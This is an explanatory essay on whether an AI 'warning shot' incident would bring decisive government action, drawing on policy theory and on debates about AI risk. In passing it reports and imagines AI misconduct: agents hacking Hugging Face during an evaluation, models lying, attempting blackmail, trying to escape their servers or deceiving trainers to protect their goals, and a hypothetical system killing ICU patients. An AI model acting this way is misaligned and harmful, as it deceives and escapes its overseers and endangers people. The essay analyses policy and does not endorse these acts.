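# Whether an AI warning shot would produce decisive government action

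## What a warning shot is and what would count as decisive action

A warning shot is an event that shows a larger danger to a wide audience while there is still time to act on it. In writing about AI safety, the term usually means a frightening but survivable incident in which an AI system does serious harm, or comes close, and people can see that a more capable system might do far worse. Many people who worry about such systems expect governments to do little until an incident like this happens, and a great deal afterwards. The second expectation is a claim about politics that can be tested against past crises.

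The claim that a warning shot would produce decisive action appears in real plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's compliance with limits on AI, includes a short story set in the late 2020s, which it presents as a plausible future rather than a forecast. In the story, the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a national project and are racing each other. A rogue AI system then carries out a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. The attack leads governments to recognise a "warning shot" and agree to restrict the size of new training runs, the computations that produce an AI model.

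Other plans do not specify a trigger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt work on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). Governments would use it "if and when there is political will to do so". An incident is one obvious source of that will, though Barnett and Scher also ask how to build a common understanding of the risk beforehand. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made support for much stronger regulation depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" (quoted in the forum essay *Preparing for a warning shot*).

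### Harm, near misses, demonstrations and disclosures

Writers disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as a warning shot. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of cases from older technologies, lists the competing terms. Under one definition, a warning shot must be a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. A "warning sign" is any event that raises concern, harmful or not. A "fire alarm" makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. *Preparing for a warning shot* requires a public display of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. That would exclude a case where a terrorist gets help from an obedient chatbot.

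A worse flaw in the catastrophe definition is that it counts an event as a warning shot only if the event reduces the danger. This makes warning shots effective by definition, whatever the historical record shows. The definition also has to include widely noticed events that led to no action.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sets out a standard vocabulary for actual harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An incident that causes a death is a serious incident. One that disrupts a society and may exceed that society's capacity to cope with its own resources is an AI disaster. The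 paper classes events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses, as hazards.

The US military had a near miss of this sort in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which relayed a CNN report that September. An intelligence report identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when the military discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Nobody was hurt, and the public learned of the incident only because people talked to reporters.

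In a laboratory demonstration, investigators provoke the dangerous behaviour on purpose. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, described tests by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, in which four major chatbots produced plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the electricity grid. A senator responded by planning a hearing for January. Demonstrations are inexpensive and repeatable, but easy to dismiss. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book that argues for halting the race towards superintelligence, lists laboratory cases of AI systems that lied, attempted blackmail or tried to escape their servers, and calls the world's response "a collective shrug". It attributes this response partly to the fact that the systems misbehaved only some of the time, in contrived settings, and may have been playing a role.

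Another kind of warning shot is disclosure by a company. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The hack also did actual harm, so the categories overlap. Disclosures differ because the public depends on the developer for the first account, including its timing and much of its wording.

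Judging by AI Impacts' catalogue, more harm does not reliably bring more action. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, a global treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. Dolly the cloned sheep hurt nobody, yet AI Impacts lists her among the events behind Europe's lasting moratorium on genetically modified organisms. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts records no significant policy change on risky virus research. These are memorable cases rather than a sample, so they give no success rate, but they do show that a high death toll does not guarantee an adequate response.

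### The chain from event to enforcement

For an incident to produce the hoped-for result, six things have to happen:

1. People notice the event.
2. Those who must act attribute it to AI.
3. They read it as a sign of worse to come.
4. That reading turns into political demand.
5. Legislators or officials turn the demand into binding measures.
6. Authorities enforce the measures in time.

Even the first step, noticing the event, cannot be taken for granted. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools and network access. OpenAI was running the agents that breached Hugging Face, but it did not know about the breach until a week after the event, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

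Attribution means establishing what caused an event, with enough evidence to convince those who must act. A pandemic might leave nothing comparable to the logs that a computer break-in usually leaves. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, and proving that an AI system had helped someone design a virus would require evidence of the AI's role as well as the virus's origin.

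Two people can also agree that AI caused an event and draw opposite lessons. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist who tricks an AI system into helping with a bioweapon. The developers could reply that the trick worked only because the model was too dumb to spot it, so models must become more intelligent. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) denies that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that AI had gone rogue, and argues that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Prior beliefs are also hard to change. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25%, which is still very small, after a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

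A warning shot can create political demand for the wrong response, such as more AI for defence or a faster race with a rival. Tan (2025) uses a game-theoretic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* to argue that disasters short of extinction would not slow such a race, because the winner would still take everything.

The last link depends most on technology. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a regime that forbids training runs above a certain size. Such a regime works only while dangerous models need large clusters of chips that inspectors can find. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slow rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in two years, which would still take a conspicuous facility. At the fast rate, it would need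 about 28. Control is harder still once a model exists, because a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett lists fifteen developments that threaten later control, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse and six as difficult. None has a clearly marked point of no return, so a legislature could miss the deadline without knowing that there was one. For now, control is easier than this may suggest, because a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

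Now put numbers on the chain. These are invented, purely to show the arithmetic. If each link holds with probability 0.8, the whole chain holds with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

If six links each have a 0.8 chance of holding once all the earlier ones have held, the chance that all six hold is about 0.26. Someone estimating the links one at a time will probably give how often each link holds across all incidents instead. Multiplying those figures is reliable only if the links are independent, and they are not.

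Dependence between the links can raise the overall probability. If half of all incidents are clear-cut, with every link at 0.95, and half are murky, with every link at 0.65, each link still averages 0.8. But all six links hold in about 74% of the clear-cut incidents and 8% of the murky ones, for an overall probability of 0.41. Dependence can also lower the probability. Suppose half of incidents are severe and are certain to get noticed, alarm people and create demand, but the damage and confusion cut attribution, lawmaking and enforcement to 0.6 each. If the other half are mild and have the reverse pattern, every link again averages 0.8, but the whole chain holds with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. If all anyone knows is that each link holds in 80% of incidents, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the same 20% of incidents fail at every link, and 0 if the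 failures are spread so that every incident fails at some link, which is possible because the six failure rates add up to 120%.

Two further complications mostly make decisive action more likely. First, there may be several incidents. Three independent tries at 0.26 give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds, although audiences may also get used to bad news. Second, a response can skip a link. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some American officials already wanted to topple the government of Iraq before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and used the attacks as an opportunity to do so. Politicians who already wanted limits on superintelligence might use a minor AI accident in the same way, whatever the accident showed.

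### Five tests of decisive action

Decisive action means government measures that pass all five of the tests below. Governments nearly always do something after a shock, such as holding hearings, appointing commissions or announcing funds, but these steps alone do not count as decisive.

| Test | What the measure must do | A response that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Take effect while it can still control the danger | A training limit that arrives after dangerous models fit on a few untracked chips |
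| Binding | Impose legal duties, with consequences for breaking them | A pledge that a company can drop |
| Aimed at the cause | Change what produced the danger | Repairs to the breached network and nothing else |
| Large enough | Match the scale of the danger | A fine that a developer can treat as a running cost |
| Lasting | Outlive the public's attention | A rule that lapses, or that loses its inspectors, within a few years |

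The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can act decisively after a warning shot. They agreed to it two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. It binds its parties, targets the chemicals responsible, provides for phasing them out, and remains in force. Scientists had predicted the damage before measurements confirmed it, which gave governments a head start.

Whether a measure passes these tests depends on which danger it is judged against. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers. The law looks prompt, binding and well aimed as a response to oil spills, but it did nothing about climate change, the larger danger of fossil fuels. "Large enough" is the most contestable test for AI, because people who put the risk of catastrophe at a fraction of a percent and people who expect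 extinction by default will not agree on how large a measure needs to be.

The tests also separate relief, which limits the damage from an event that has just happened, from prevention, which makes a repeat or something worse less likely. If an AI agent shut down a city's water supply, restoring the water and compensating residents would be relief, while rules on who may run such agents, and with what safeguards, would be prevention. Some measures fall between the two. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments concluded treaties on early notification and mutual assistance, which would make the next accident less damaging but not less likely. Italy's closure of its nuclear plants after a referendum was prevention, because it prevented a repeat on Italian soil. Relief can save many lives, but a government can be excellent at it without reducing the original danger.

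### Four ways a response can fail

The plainest failure is delay: the right measure arrives after the danger has outgrown it.

A response hits the wrong target when it is strong but addresses something other than the cause of the danger. If Anyone Builds It uses the invasion of Iraq as its example. AI Impacts cites mad cow disease, which contributed to the European backlash against genetically modified organisms even though it came from feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal and had little to do with genetic engineering.

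Emergency powers give officials legal authority to act during a declared emergency without the usual consent or review. Some AI incidents may call for them, since an agent spreading between networks could keep spreading while a normal review took place. Officials misuse these powers when they use them for other purposes, such as silencing critics, or keep them after the emergency has passed. After an AI incident, a government might use them to take over the leading developers and speed up their work. Barnett and Scher assess a US government race to develop AI in this way, and rate the risks of losing control of AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule all as high.

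Institutional disruption is damage that a crisis does to the bodies that are supposed to respond to it. The OECD's definition of an AI disaster allows for it by referring to a society's capacity to cope. This possibility is a problem for anyone counting on a large shock, because the events most likely to create political will may also leave ministries, regulators and diplomats least able to act on it. Barnett similarly argues that if the United States and China went to war, their leaders would have to rebuild diplomatic channels before they could negotiate any restraint, even if both sides came to see AI as a threat to everyone's survival.

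How often responses fail in these ways affects what governments should do before any incident. If warning shots dependably bring decisive action, governments lose little by waiting, and they learn enough about the danger to write rules that address it, as Amodei wants. If warning shots do not, a safety plan that waits for an incident can't rely on governments to act decisively afterward. Barnett proposes relatively cheap measures now, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, so that stronger measures remain possible. *Preparing for a warning shot* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same uncertainty, that preparation may determine whether the response goes well or badly.

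## Political science on when crises change policy

People can notice an incident and agree on its cause without any law changing. Political scientists have studied why some incidents change policy and others don't since the early 1970s, mostly in the United States and mostly after events unrelated to AI. Five of their theories apply to a warning shot. To compare them, suppose that an AI agent running on a frontier model shuts off the water supply of a mid-sized city for a week. Several people die, and investigators show within days that the agent did it. Nobody disputes this, so what governments do next depends on politics.

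### A problem, a solution and political willingness

The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why federal officials took up some problems and left others alone. He noticed the pattern behind his theory while working on health care and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, described three streams of activity that run mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials come to treat a condition as the government's business because a statistic worsens, a programme fails or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists draft proposals and argue over them, often for years before any politician is interested. In the politics stream, elections, pressure groups and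 the public mood change what leaders are willing to do.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political willingness coincide. Someone still has to use the window, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time, money and reputation into a proposal and attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

The solution has to exist before the crisis because there is rarely time to invent one afterwards. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons why windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people leave, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, or no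 single alternative emerges. A legislature can move fast when the drafting is largely done. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Justice Department had wanted many of its provisions for years.

After the water incident, governments would most likely adopt something that already existed in draft. Kingdon found that specialists tend to drop proposals that look technically unworkable, offend prevailing values or cost too much. A duty to report AI incidents would easily pass these tests, as would a fund to buy AI defences for waterworks, which the companies selling those defences would lobby for. An international halt to frontier training would be more likely to be dropped, because states cannot yet fully verify one another's compliance.

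Kingdon thought that a disaster usually puts an issue on the agenda only if it confirms a worry people already had, or if similar events follow and show that the first was no fluke. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a further step after an issue reaches the agenda, in which a government picks one of several competing ideas and makes it official policy. Enforcement comes later still, and Kingdon's theory barely covers it.

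### Which events draw attention, and who uses it

The political scientist Thomas Birkland asked which disasters push a problem up the policy agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a potential focusing event as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates the harm in a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

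Timing matters because officials or companies that learn of an event first can prepare an explanation or keep quiet. When everyone learns at once, groups that want change can offer their own account before an official one is established. The water incident meets every condition. The US military's near miss over the Chinese cargo ship does not, because the public heard of it only through leaks. Nor does the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had time to write its own announcement. Rarity also matters, because if AI failures become routine, each one will draw less attention than the last.

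Birkland compared how Congress dealt with earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention alone rarely produced law in these cases. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to Washington with proposals for research and safer building, so legislators spent much of their time on preventing damage. No comparable group of experts pressed for prevention after hurricanes, and legislators talked mostly about relief. Oil spills had organised groups on two sides, and Congress had argued over liability for more than a decade without result when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Environmental groups then used the public's anger to break the deadlock.

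AI looks more like oil than like hurricanes because it already has advocacy groups with draft laws and companies with lobbyists. Under Birkland's theory, hearings after the water incident would therefore cover prevention as well as relief. The companies would call the incident a freak event, while their critics would call it typical. Without the critics, the city would get only bottled water, compensation and perhaps a new control room. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) caution in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, so it is uncertain how far the comparison with oil applies.

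### Long stability, then abrupt change

Experts can also keep a policy from changing. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for what became a standard book on agendas, begins with nuclear power. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later they were just as firmly convinced that it was dangerous. That puts the change in opinion about four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people now tend to remember as the cause.

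Baumgartner and Jones begin with the policy subsystem, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies that handles an issue with little outside interference. Its members share a favourable image of the subject, and policy changes in small steps. Critics who lose inside the circle look for another venue, such as a court, a different congressional committee or a state government. If one takes up the case, publicity draws in more participants, each one makes it more likely that another will join, and a worse image of the industry spreads. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), Baumgartner and Jones use the term "subsystem collapse" for changes that let groups unfriendly to the industry into the policy process in critical ways.

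*Essays on Policy Dynamics* stresses that the same institutions produce many small adjustments and a significant number of radical departures. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a name borrowed from evolutionary biology. It happens partly because a legislature can attend to only a few issues at a time, so most problems wait.

Some invented numbers show what this could mean for a warning shot. Suppose that pressure for AI regulation builds up over the years and that institutions resist it until it reaches 10 units, then release all of it in one large reform. The water incident adds 3 units. If the pressure was 5 beforehand, the total is 8 and very little happens. If it was 8, the total is 11, and the reform is nearly four times the size of the incident's contribution. A minor incident could therefore set off a reform that a worse one had failed to produce a few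 years earlier. Forecasting the response would require knowing the pressure and the threshold, and nobody can measure either.

The theory also predicts a quarrel over jurisdiction. Technology ministries, standards bodies and the AI companies themselves would have to share the issue with water regulators, prosecutors, courts and defence ministries. The remedy would depend partly on who took charge. A water regulator would write rules for waterworks, a prosecutor would look for someone to charge, and a defence ministry might want to use the model itself. A strong response could therefore easily hit the wrong target. The theory fits AI only loosely, though, because Baumgartner and Jones were describing the collapse of arrangements that had been stable for decades, and AI policy has hardly had time to form any.

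### Why attention fades

A reform also has to outlast the public's interest in it. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. The problem exists, often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, alarms the public, which is also euphorically confident that society can solve the problem soon.
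3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them.
4. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about it, others get bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs wrote that the new institutions and programmes the cycle produces "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal agency that ran much of the War on Poverty in the 1960s. But a successor agency replaced it within about three years of the article, and Congress abolished the successor in 1981. Some of the programmes the office had started survived, including Head Start, which offers early education to poor children. A programme with its own beneficiaries may be safer than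 the agency above it. This matters for the design of an AI regulator, since a regulator has few beneficiaries who would notice its absence.

According to Downs, problems tend to go through the cycle when a minority suffers from them much more than most people do, when the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when they are not, or are no longer, exciting. The water incident fits well because one city suffered, people everywhere else still find AI useful, and television has little to show once the water is running again. Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, partly because pollution threatened almost everyone and politicians could blame it on a few rich companies. Politicians could also blame a few rich companies for AI's harms, but whether people come to feel that AI threatens almost everyone depends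 on how they interpret the incident.

Downs's third stage is the most troubling for plans that count on a warning shot. Requiring developers to report what their models can do would barely affect the public, so few people would have a reason to turn against it. A halt to new frontier models would take away products people were looking forward to and reduce the value of their pension funds. If Downs is right, support would fall fastest for the measures that might be large enough to address a danger on the scale of extinction.

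### The contest over what the event meant

The discussion so far has taken the meaning of the water incident more or less as given. In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell argue that people fight over what a crisis means, each hoping to protect a position or advance a policy. Drawing on 15 cases, they distinguish three broad ways to present a crisis. Some people call it an unfortunate accident that requires no change. Some call it a threat to a sound system that everyone should now defend. Others present it as proof that existing policy has failed and a chance to replace it.

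A crisis sets off two political contests at once. In the first, critics decide whether to blame the government, and the government decides whether to accept responsibility. In the second, reformers choose between demanding an overhaul and settling for amendments, while defenders of the existing policy choose between open resistance and containment, which can mean adopting the language of reform while changing little. A minister can lose the first contest and resign without the policy changing.

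The Madrid train bombings of March 2004 show how much can depend on the first few days after an attack. They killed more than 190 people three days before a general election. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, even as evidence mounted against Islamist militants. An attack by ETA would have supported the government's hard line on Basque terrorism, whereas an Islamist attack drew attention to its unpopular support for the war in Iraq. The government lost the election, and the new one withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq.

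After the water incident, the developer would blame the utility for giving an AI agent too much access, and the utility would blame the developer. Ministers who had courted AI investment would prefer either explanation to one in which they had ignored warnings, but the opposition would quote those warnings publicly. Safety advocates would argue that the incident shows developers cannot reliably control frontier models, which is the hardest of these claims to establish from one case. Klonick's objection to the usual interpretation of the Hugging Face breach is part of a similar dispute. The explanation that prevails determines whether the remedy is tighter access rules at utilities, a lawsuit, or limits on the models.

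Boin, 't Hart and McConnell also suggest that leaders tended to fare worse after a crisis when its causes seemed to lie in their own conduct or when they had been in office for a long time, and better when an expert commission ran the inquiry. A newly elected government might therefore embrace AI regulation after an incident, since it could blame its predecessor. A long-serving government would have reason to appoint a commission and wait, and its measures might then come too late.

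### Where the predictions conflict

Suppose that six months have passed since the water incident, and legislators have held hearings but passed nothing. Under Kingdon's theory, the chance has probably gone. Under Baumgartner and Jones's theory, the lack of legislation is only weak evidence that policy won't change, since opinion on nuclear power took two decades to turn, and courts and regulators may still be getting involved. Someone with a draft bill would therefore do better to take whatever can pass this month if Kingdon is right, but to hold out and recruit more allies if Baumgartner and Jones are.

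A second conflict concerns the role of specialists. In Birkland's account, earthquake engineers turned attention into law, while in Baumgartner and Jones's, nuclear specialists kept outsiders away. Both accounts can be right, because the experts had different interests. Engineers lose nothing when buildings get stronger, but nuclear officials' careers depended on nuclear power. AI safety researchers are hard to place because many of them want stricter rules and many work for the companies those rules would cover.

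The theories also disagree about publicity. Baumgartner and Jones argue that more publicity usually weakens the industry's hold on policy. Boin and his colleagues give one reason it could backfire, which is that ministers who would lose office by admitting fault may defend the existing policy harder when everyone is watching. In the longer term, Downs's theory allows for a regulator that survives with too little money and attention, while Baumgartner and Jones would expect a new period of stability in which the new arrangements become as hard to change as the old ones were.

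Across the five accounts, the response depends on attention, available drafts, organised advocates, accumulated pressure, the cost of the remedy and the struggle over blame. In all of them, the true size of the underlying danger matters only as far as people perceive it. An incident that points to human extinction and one that points to more water outages would therefore get similar responses if they looked alike on the news. Governments could promptly pass a binding, lasting law that still falls far short of what the danger requires.

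### Explaining past windows and forecasting new ones

These theories are much better at explaining reforms than at predicting them. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Attention was intense, President Obama wanted action, and two senators produced a bipartisan proposal for wider background checks on gun buyers. In April 2013 it won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. In May 2022 another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and a month later President Biden signed a gun law, though a narrower one. Kingdon's theory easily explains both outcomes, since political willingness was missing in 2013 and present in 2022. But to predict either outcome in the week after the shooting, someone applying the theory would have needed to know already how senators were going to vote.

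Writers can define a window by its outcome, saying that it was open if a law passed and that the streams never quite met if none did. Used this way, the theory cannot be wrong, and the catastrophe definition of a warning shot has the same flaw. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, attributes both the theory's popularity and its weakness to concepts flexible enough to fit most situations, and says most scholars apply them superficially, without connecting them to empirical results. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the framework is meant to explain policymaking when there is more than one way to think about a problem. AI fits that description well, but this also means that two analysts can look at the same week of news and disagree about whether a window is open.

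A fair test would set the criteria for an open window in advance. An analyst might count a window as open when an issue has led the news for two weeks, a bill exists in draft and the leaders of the legislature have promised a vote. The proportion of such windows that produced laws could then serve as a forecast. Birkland's use of the word "potential" partly meets this standard, because his criteria describe the event without assuming its consequences. Statistical comparisons of many disasters go further, since they can start from the events and so include those that changed nothing.

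Punctuated equilibrium theory has passed an empirical test, though on a different question from when crises change policy. Baumgartner and Jones and their co-authors typically follow American policies and institutions over about 50 years. If governments adjusted smoothly to many small, independent pressures, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. Actual changes in the US federal budget cluster more tightly around small adjustments and include more extreme jumps than a bell curve would predict, as the theory implies. This pattern shows how common jumps are across all programmes, but it can't be used to predict which programme will jump next.

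The evidence for the other two theories is thinner. The US government has tended to create and reorganise agencies during or just after a peak of public concern, which fits Downs's theory, but the timing varies by policy area. Boin and his colleagues use fifteen cases to suggest which conditions matter, but that is too few to estimate odds. Their theory also has a circularity problem, because observers often judge whose account won by looking at what the government did.

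Forecasters can still check some of the conditions before an AI incident happens, including whether a draft bill on frontier models exists, which groups would fight for it, who has jurisdiction, how long the government has been in office and when it next faces an election. A country with a good draft, strong advocates and new leaders is more likely to act decisively than one without them, but nobody has worked out how much more likely.

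## The dispute over whether AI incidents would move governments

People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years, mostly on internet forums, about whether governments would respond to an AI disaster as they have to other disasters. Nearly all of them think the technology could be catastrophic. They had few AI incidents to learn from until recently, so they have relied heavily on comparisons with other dangers.

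### The pandemic as a practice run

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the best-known pessimistic argument in 2022. A year earlier he had been urging people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety, to treat COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. He reasoned that if governments would not ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, after a pandemic that killed millions, nobody should expect them to coordinate on AI. By his account, only a handful of researchers wanted gain-of-function research and it had done little good, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

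*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* made a similar argument in 2020. Most governments wasted the pandemic's opportunities to learn from smaller problems, notice warning signs and agree that the danger was real. Some people find gradual AI development reassuring because it would offer the same opportunities, but governments might waste those too. The author later added that countries had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions may improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

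Soares's critics replied that COVID-19 is only one case. Governments are large and their competence varies, so they can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. The United States, for example, helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Governments also had the Y2K computer bug fixed and set up programmes to track asteroids, in both cases before any disaster.

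The critics also disputed Soares's claim that lobbying after the pandemic had achieved almost nothing. Advocates got $30 billion for pandemic preparedness into President Biden's Build Back Better plan, but could not keep it there. A participant from Britain had found policy surprisingly easy to influence. Soares was judging newcomers after about a year and a half, and another participant pointed out that American campaigners often allow six to ten years for a major reform, and that the law letting Medicare negotiate drug prices followed an eight-year campaign costing $100 million.

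A defender of Soares answered that controlling AI would be harder than anything governments had ever done, so their past successes were not enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard AI would be to control. Someone who thinks modest rules would suffice can accept everything Soares says about governments and still be hopeful.

His argument also combines the claim that governments respond badly to shocks with the claim that a small group of advisers can't make them respond well. The failure to ban gain-of-function research is weaker evidence for the first claim, because nobody has established that such research caused the pandemic. Governments might respond better to an AI incident with a clear cause.

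One participant asked Soares whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within a year would change his mind. That is a fair test, and an enforced international ban would be strong evidence against his view. Events since then have provided only slight evidence against it. *If Anyone Builds It* noted in August 2025 that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding the research, but that there had been little or no global coordination.

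### Whether anyone would recognise a warning shot

The essayist Gwern doubts that incidents will persuade people at all, because people have to infer that an incident is a warning, and not everyone will. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny and made memes about them, while Microsoft patched the behaviour. Gwern uses "warning shot" only for cases where nothing bad happened, and an AI system too weak to do harm will usually look incompetent or even endearing. People can also take each near miss as evidence of safety, as some do in arguing that the Cold War's many false alarms show nuclear war was never likely.

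Specialists also disagree about what they are seeing. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the advocacy group PauseAI US, recalls that AI safety researchers used to agree that work should stop if a model ever deceived its trainers to protect its own goals. When an experiment at Anthropic produced such behaviour, they argued about whether it counted. Elmore thinks the public then got used to the idea of chatbots that lie.

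*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* also argues that an event that alarms one group may mean little to another, because people now fear AI for many different reasons, from unemployment to extinction, and get their news from different feeds. In 1957, by contrast, Americans largely shared one fear, of the Soviet Union, and the launch of the Sputnik satellite bore directly on that fear.

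The best reply to Gwern is that people can agree in advance on how to interpret an incident. Researchers could ask officials to commit to a specific response if a specific result occurs. If researchers caught a model trying to escape, they could let it continue inside a sealed simulation and record what it did next, which would be harder to dismiss as a bug than a single blocked attempt. Gwern would be wrong if officials made such a commitment and kept it after an incident that hurt nobody.

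### Waiting for the cavalry

Elmore mainly objects to people who tell her that "we just have to hope for warning shots" and who imagine that a disaster will make the slow work of persuading people unnecessary. She finds this hope callous and thinks it excuses inaction.

To show why governments might not act after an AI incident, she imagines an AI system that runs life support in intensive care units. It decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news emerges one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. A bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those who accept the finding start debating whether such patients should have been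 kept alive.

Elmore argues that an event works as a warning shot only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next. ChatGPT met these conditions for her. She had thought for years about whether machines could master language, and within months of seeing one hold a conversation, she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US.

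Some readers replied that Elmore was attacking a weak version of the idea. A better version, they said, would be to hope for windows of opportunity and prepare for them by drafting proposals, building relationships with officials and avoiding claims that would cost credibility today but sound reasonable after an incident. Elmore said she agreed with all of this. But the advice about credibility is hard to reconcile with her own view that advocates should explain the danger before the public is ready to hear it.

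*Preparing for a warning shot* gives a stronger reason to expect incidents to matter. Governments find it politically difficult to regulate an abstract, improbable danger in advance, even when the expected benefits are large. After an incident, advocates can ask them to respond to an actual failure, which governments are used to doing.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute. They think rivalry between the United States and China and weak international institutions make binding global rules on frontier AI close to impossible for now. A crisis could change that by forcing quick decisions and weakening those who would normally block them. They admit that crises have not reliably produced good governance, but say crises "frequently produce governance of some kind", and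 that its quality depends on preparation. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI safety institutes formal powers for a crisis and develop technical ways to shut models down.

So the most careful defenders of warning shots don't recommend waiting either. Elmore would focus on public understanding, and Wilkinson and colleagues on institutions. AI could advance too quickly for either kind of preparation to be finished in time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what happens if AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. It warns that governments may need years to put laws, institutions and physical protections in place, so those that start only once such systems exist will finish too late.

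If a country with little public debate and no draft ready promptly passed a well-aimed law after an incident, that would count against Elmore's view. Wilkinson and colleagues would have to reconsider theirs if governments remained deadlocked after a serious AI crisis despite having treaties and emergency powers ready.

### Threats to the powerful themselves

The most optimistic argument is that past disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting because their own lives were not usually at stake. AI could kill everyone, including them, possibly with no smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat the prospect of war, and might act without a warning shot. Governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the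 Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

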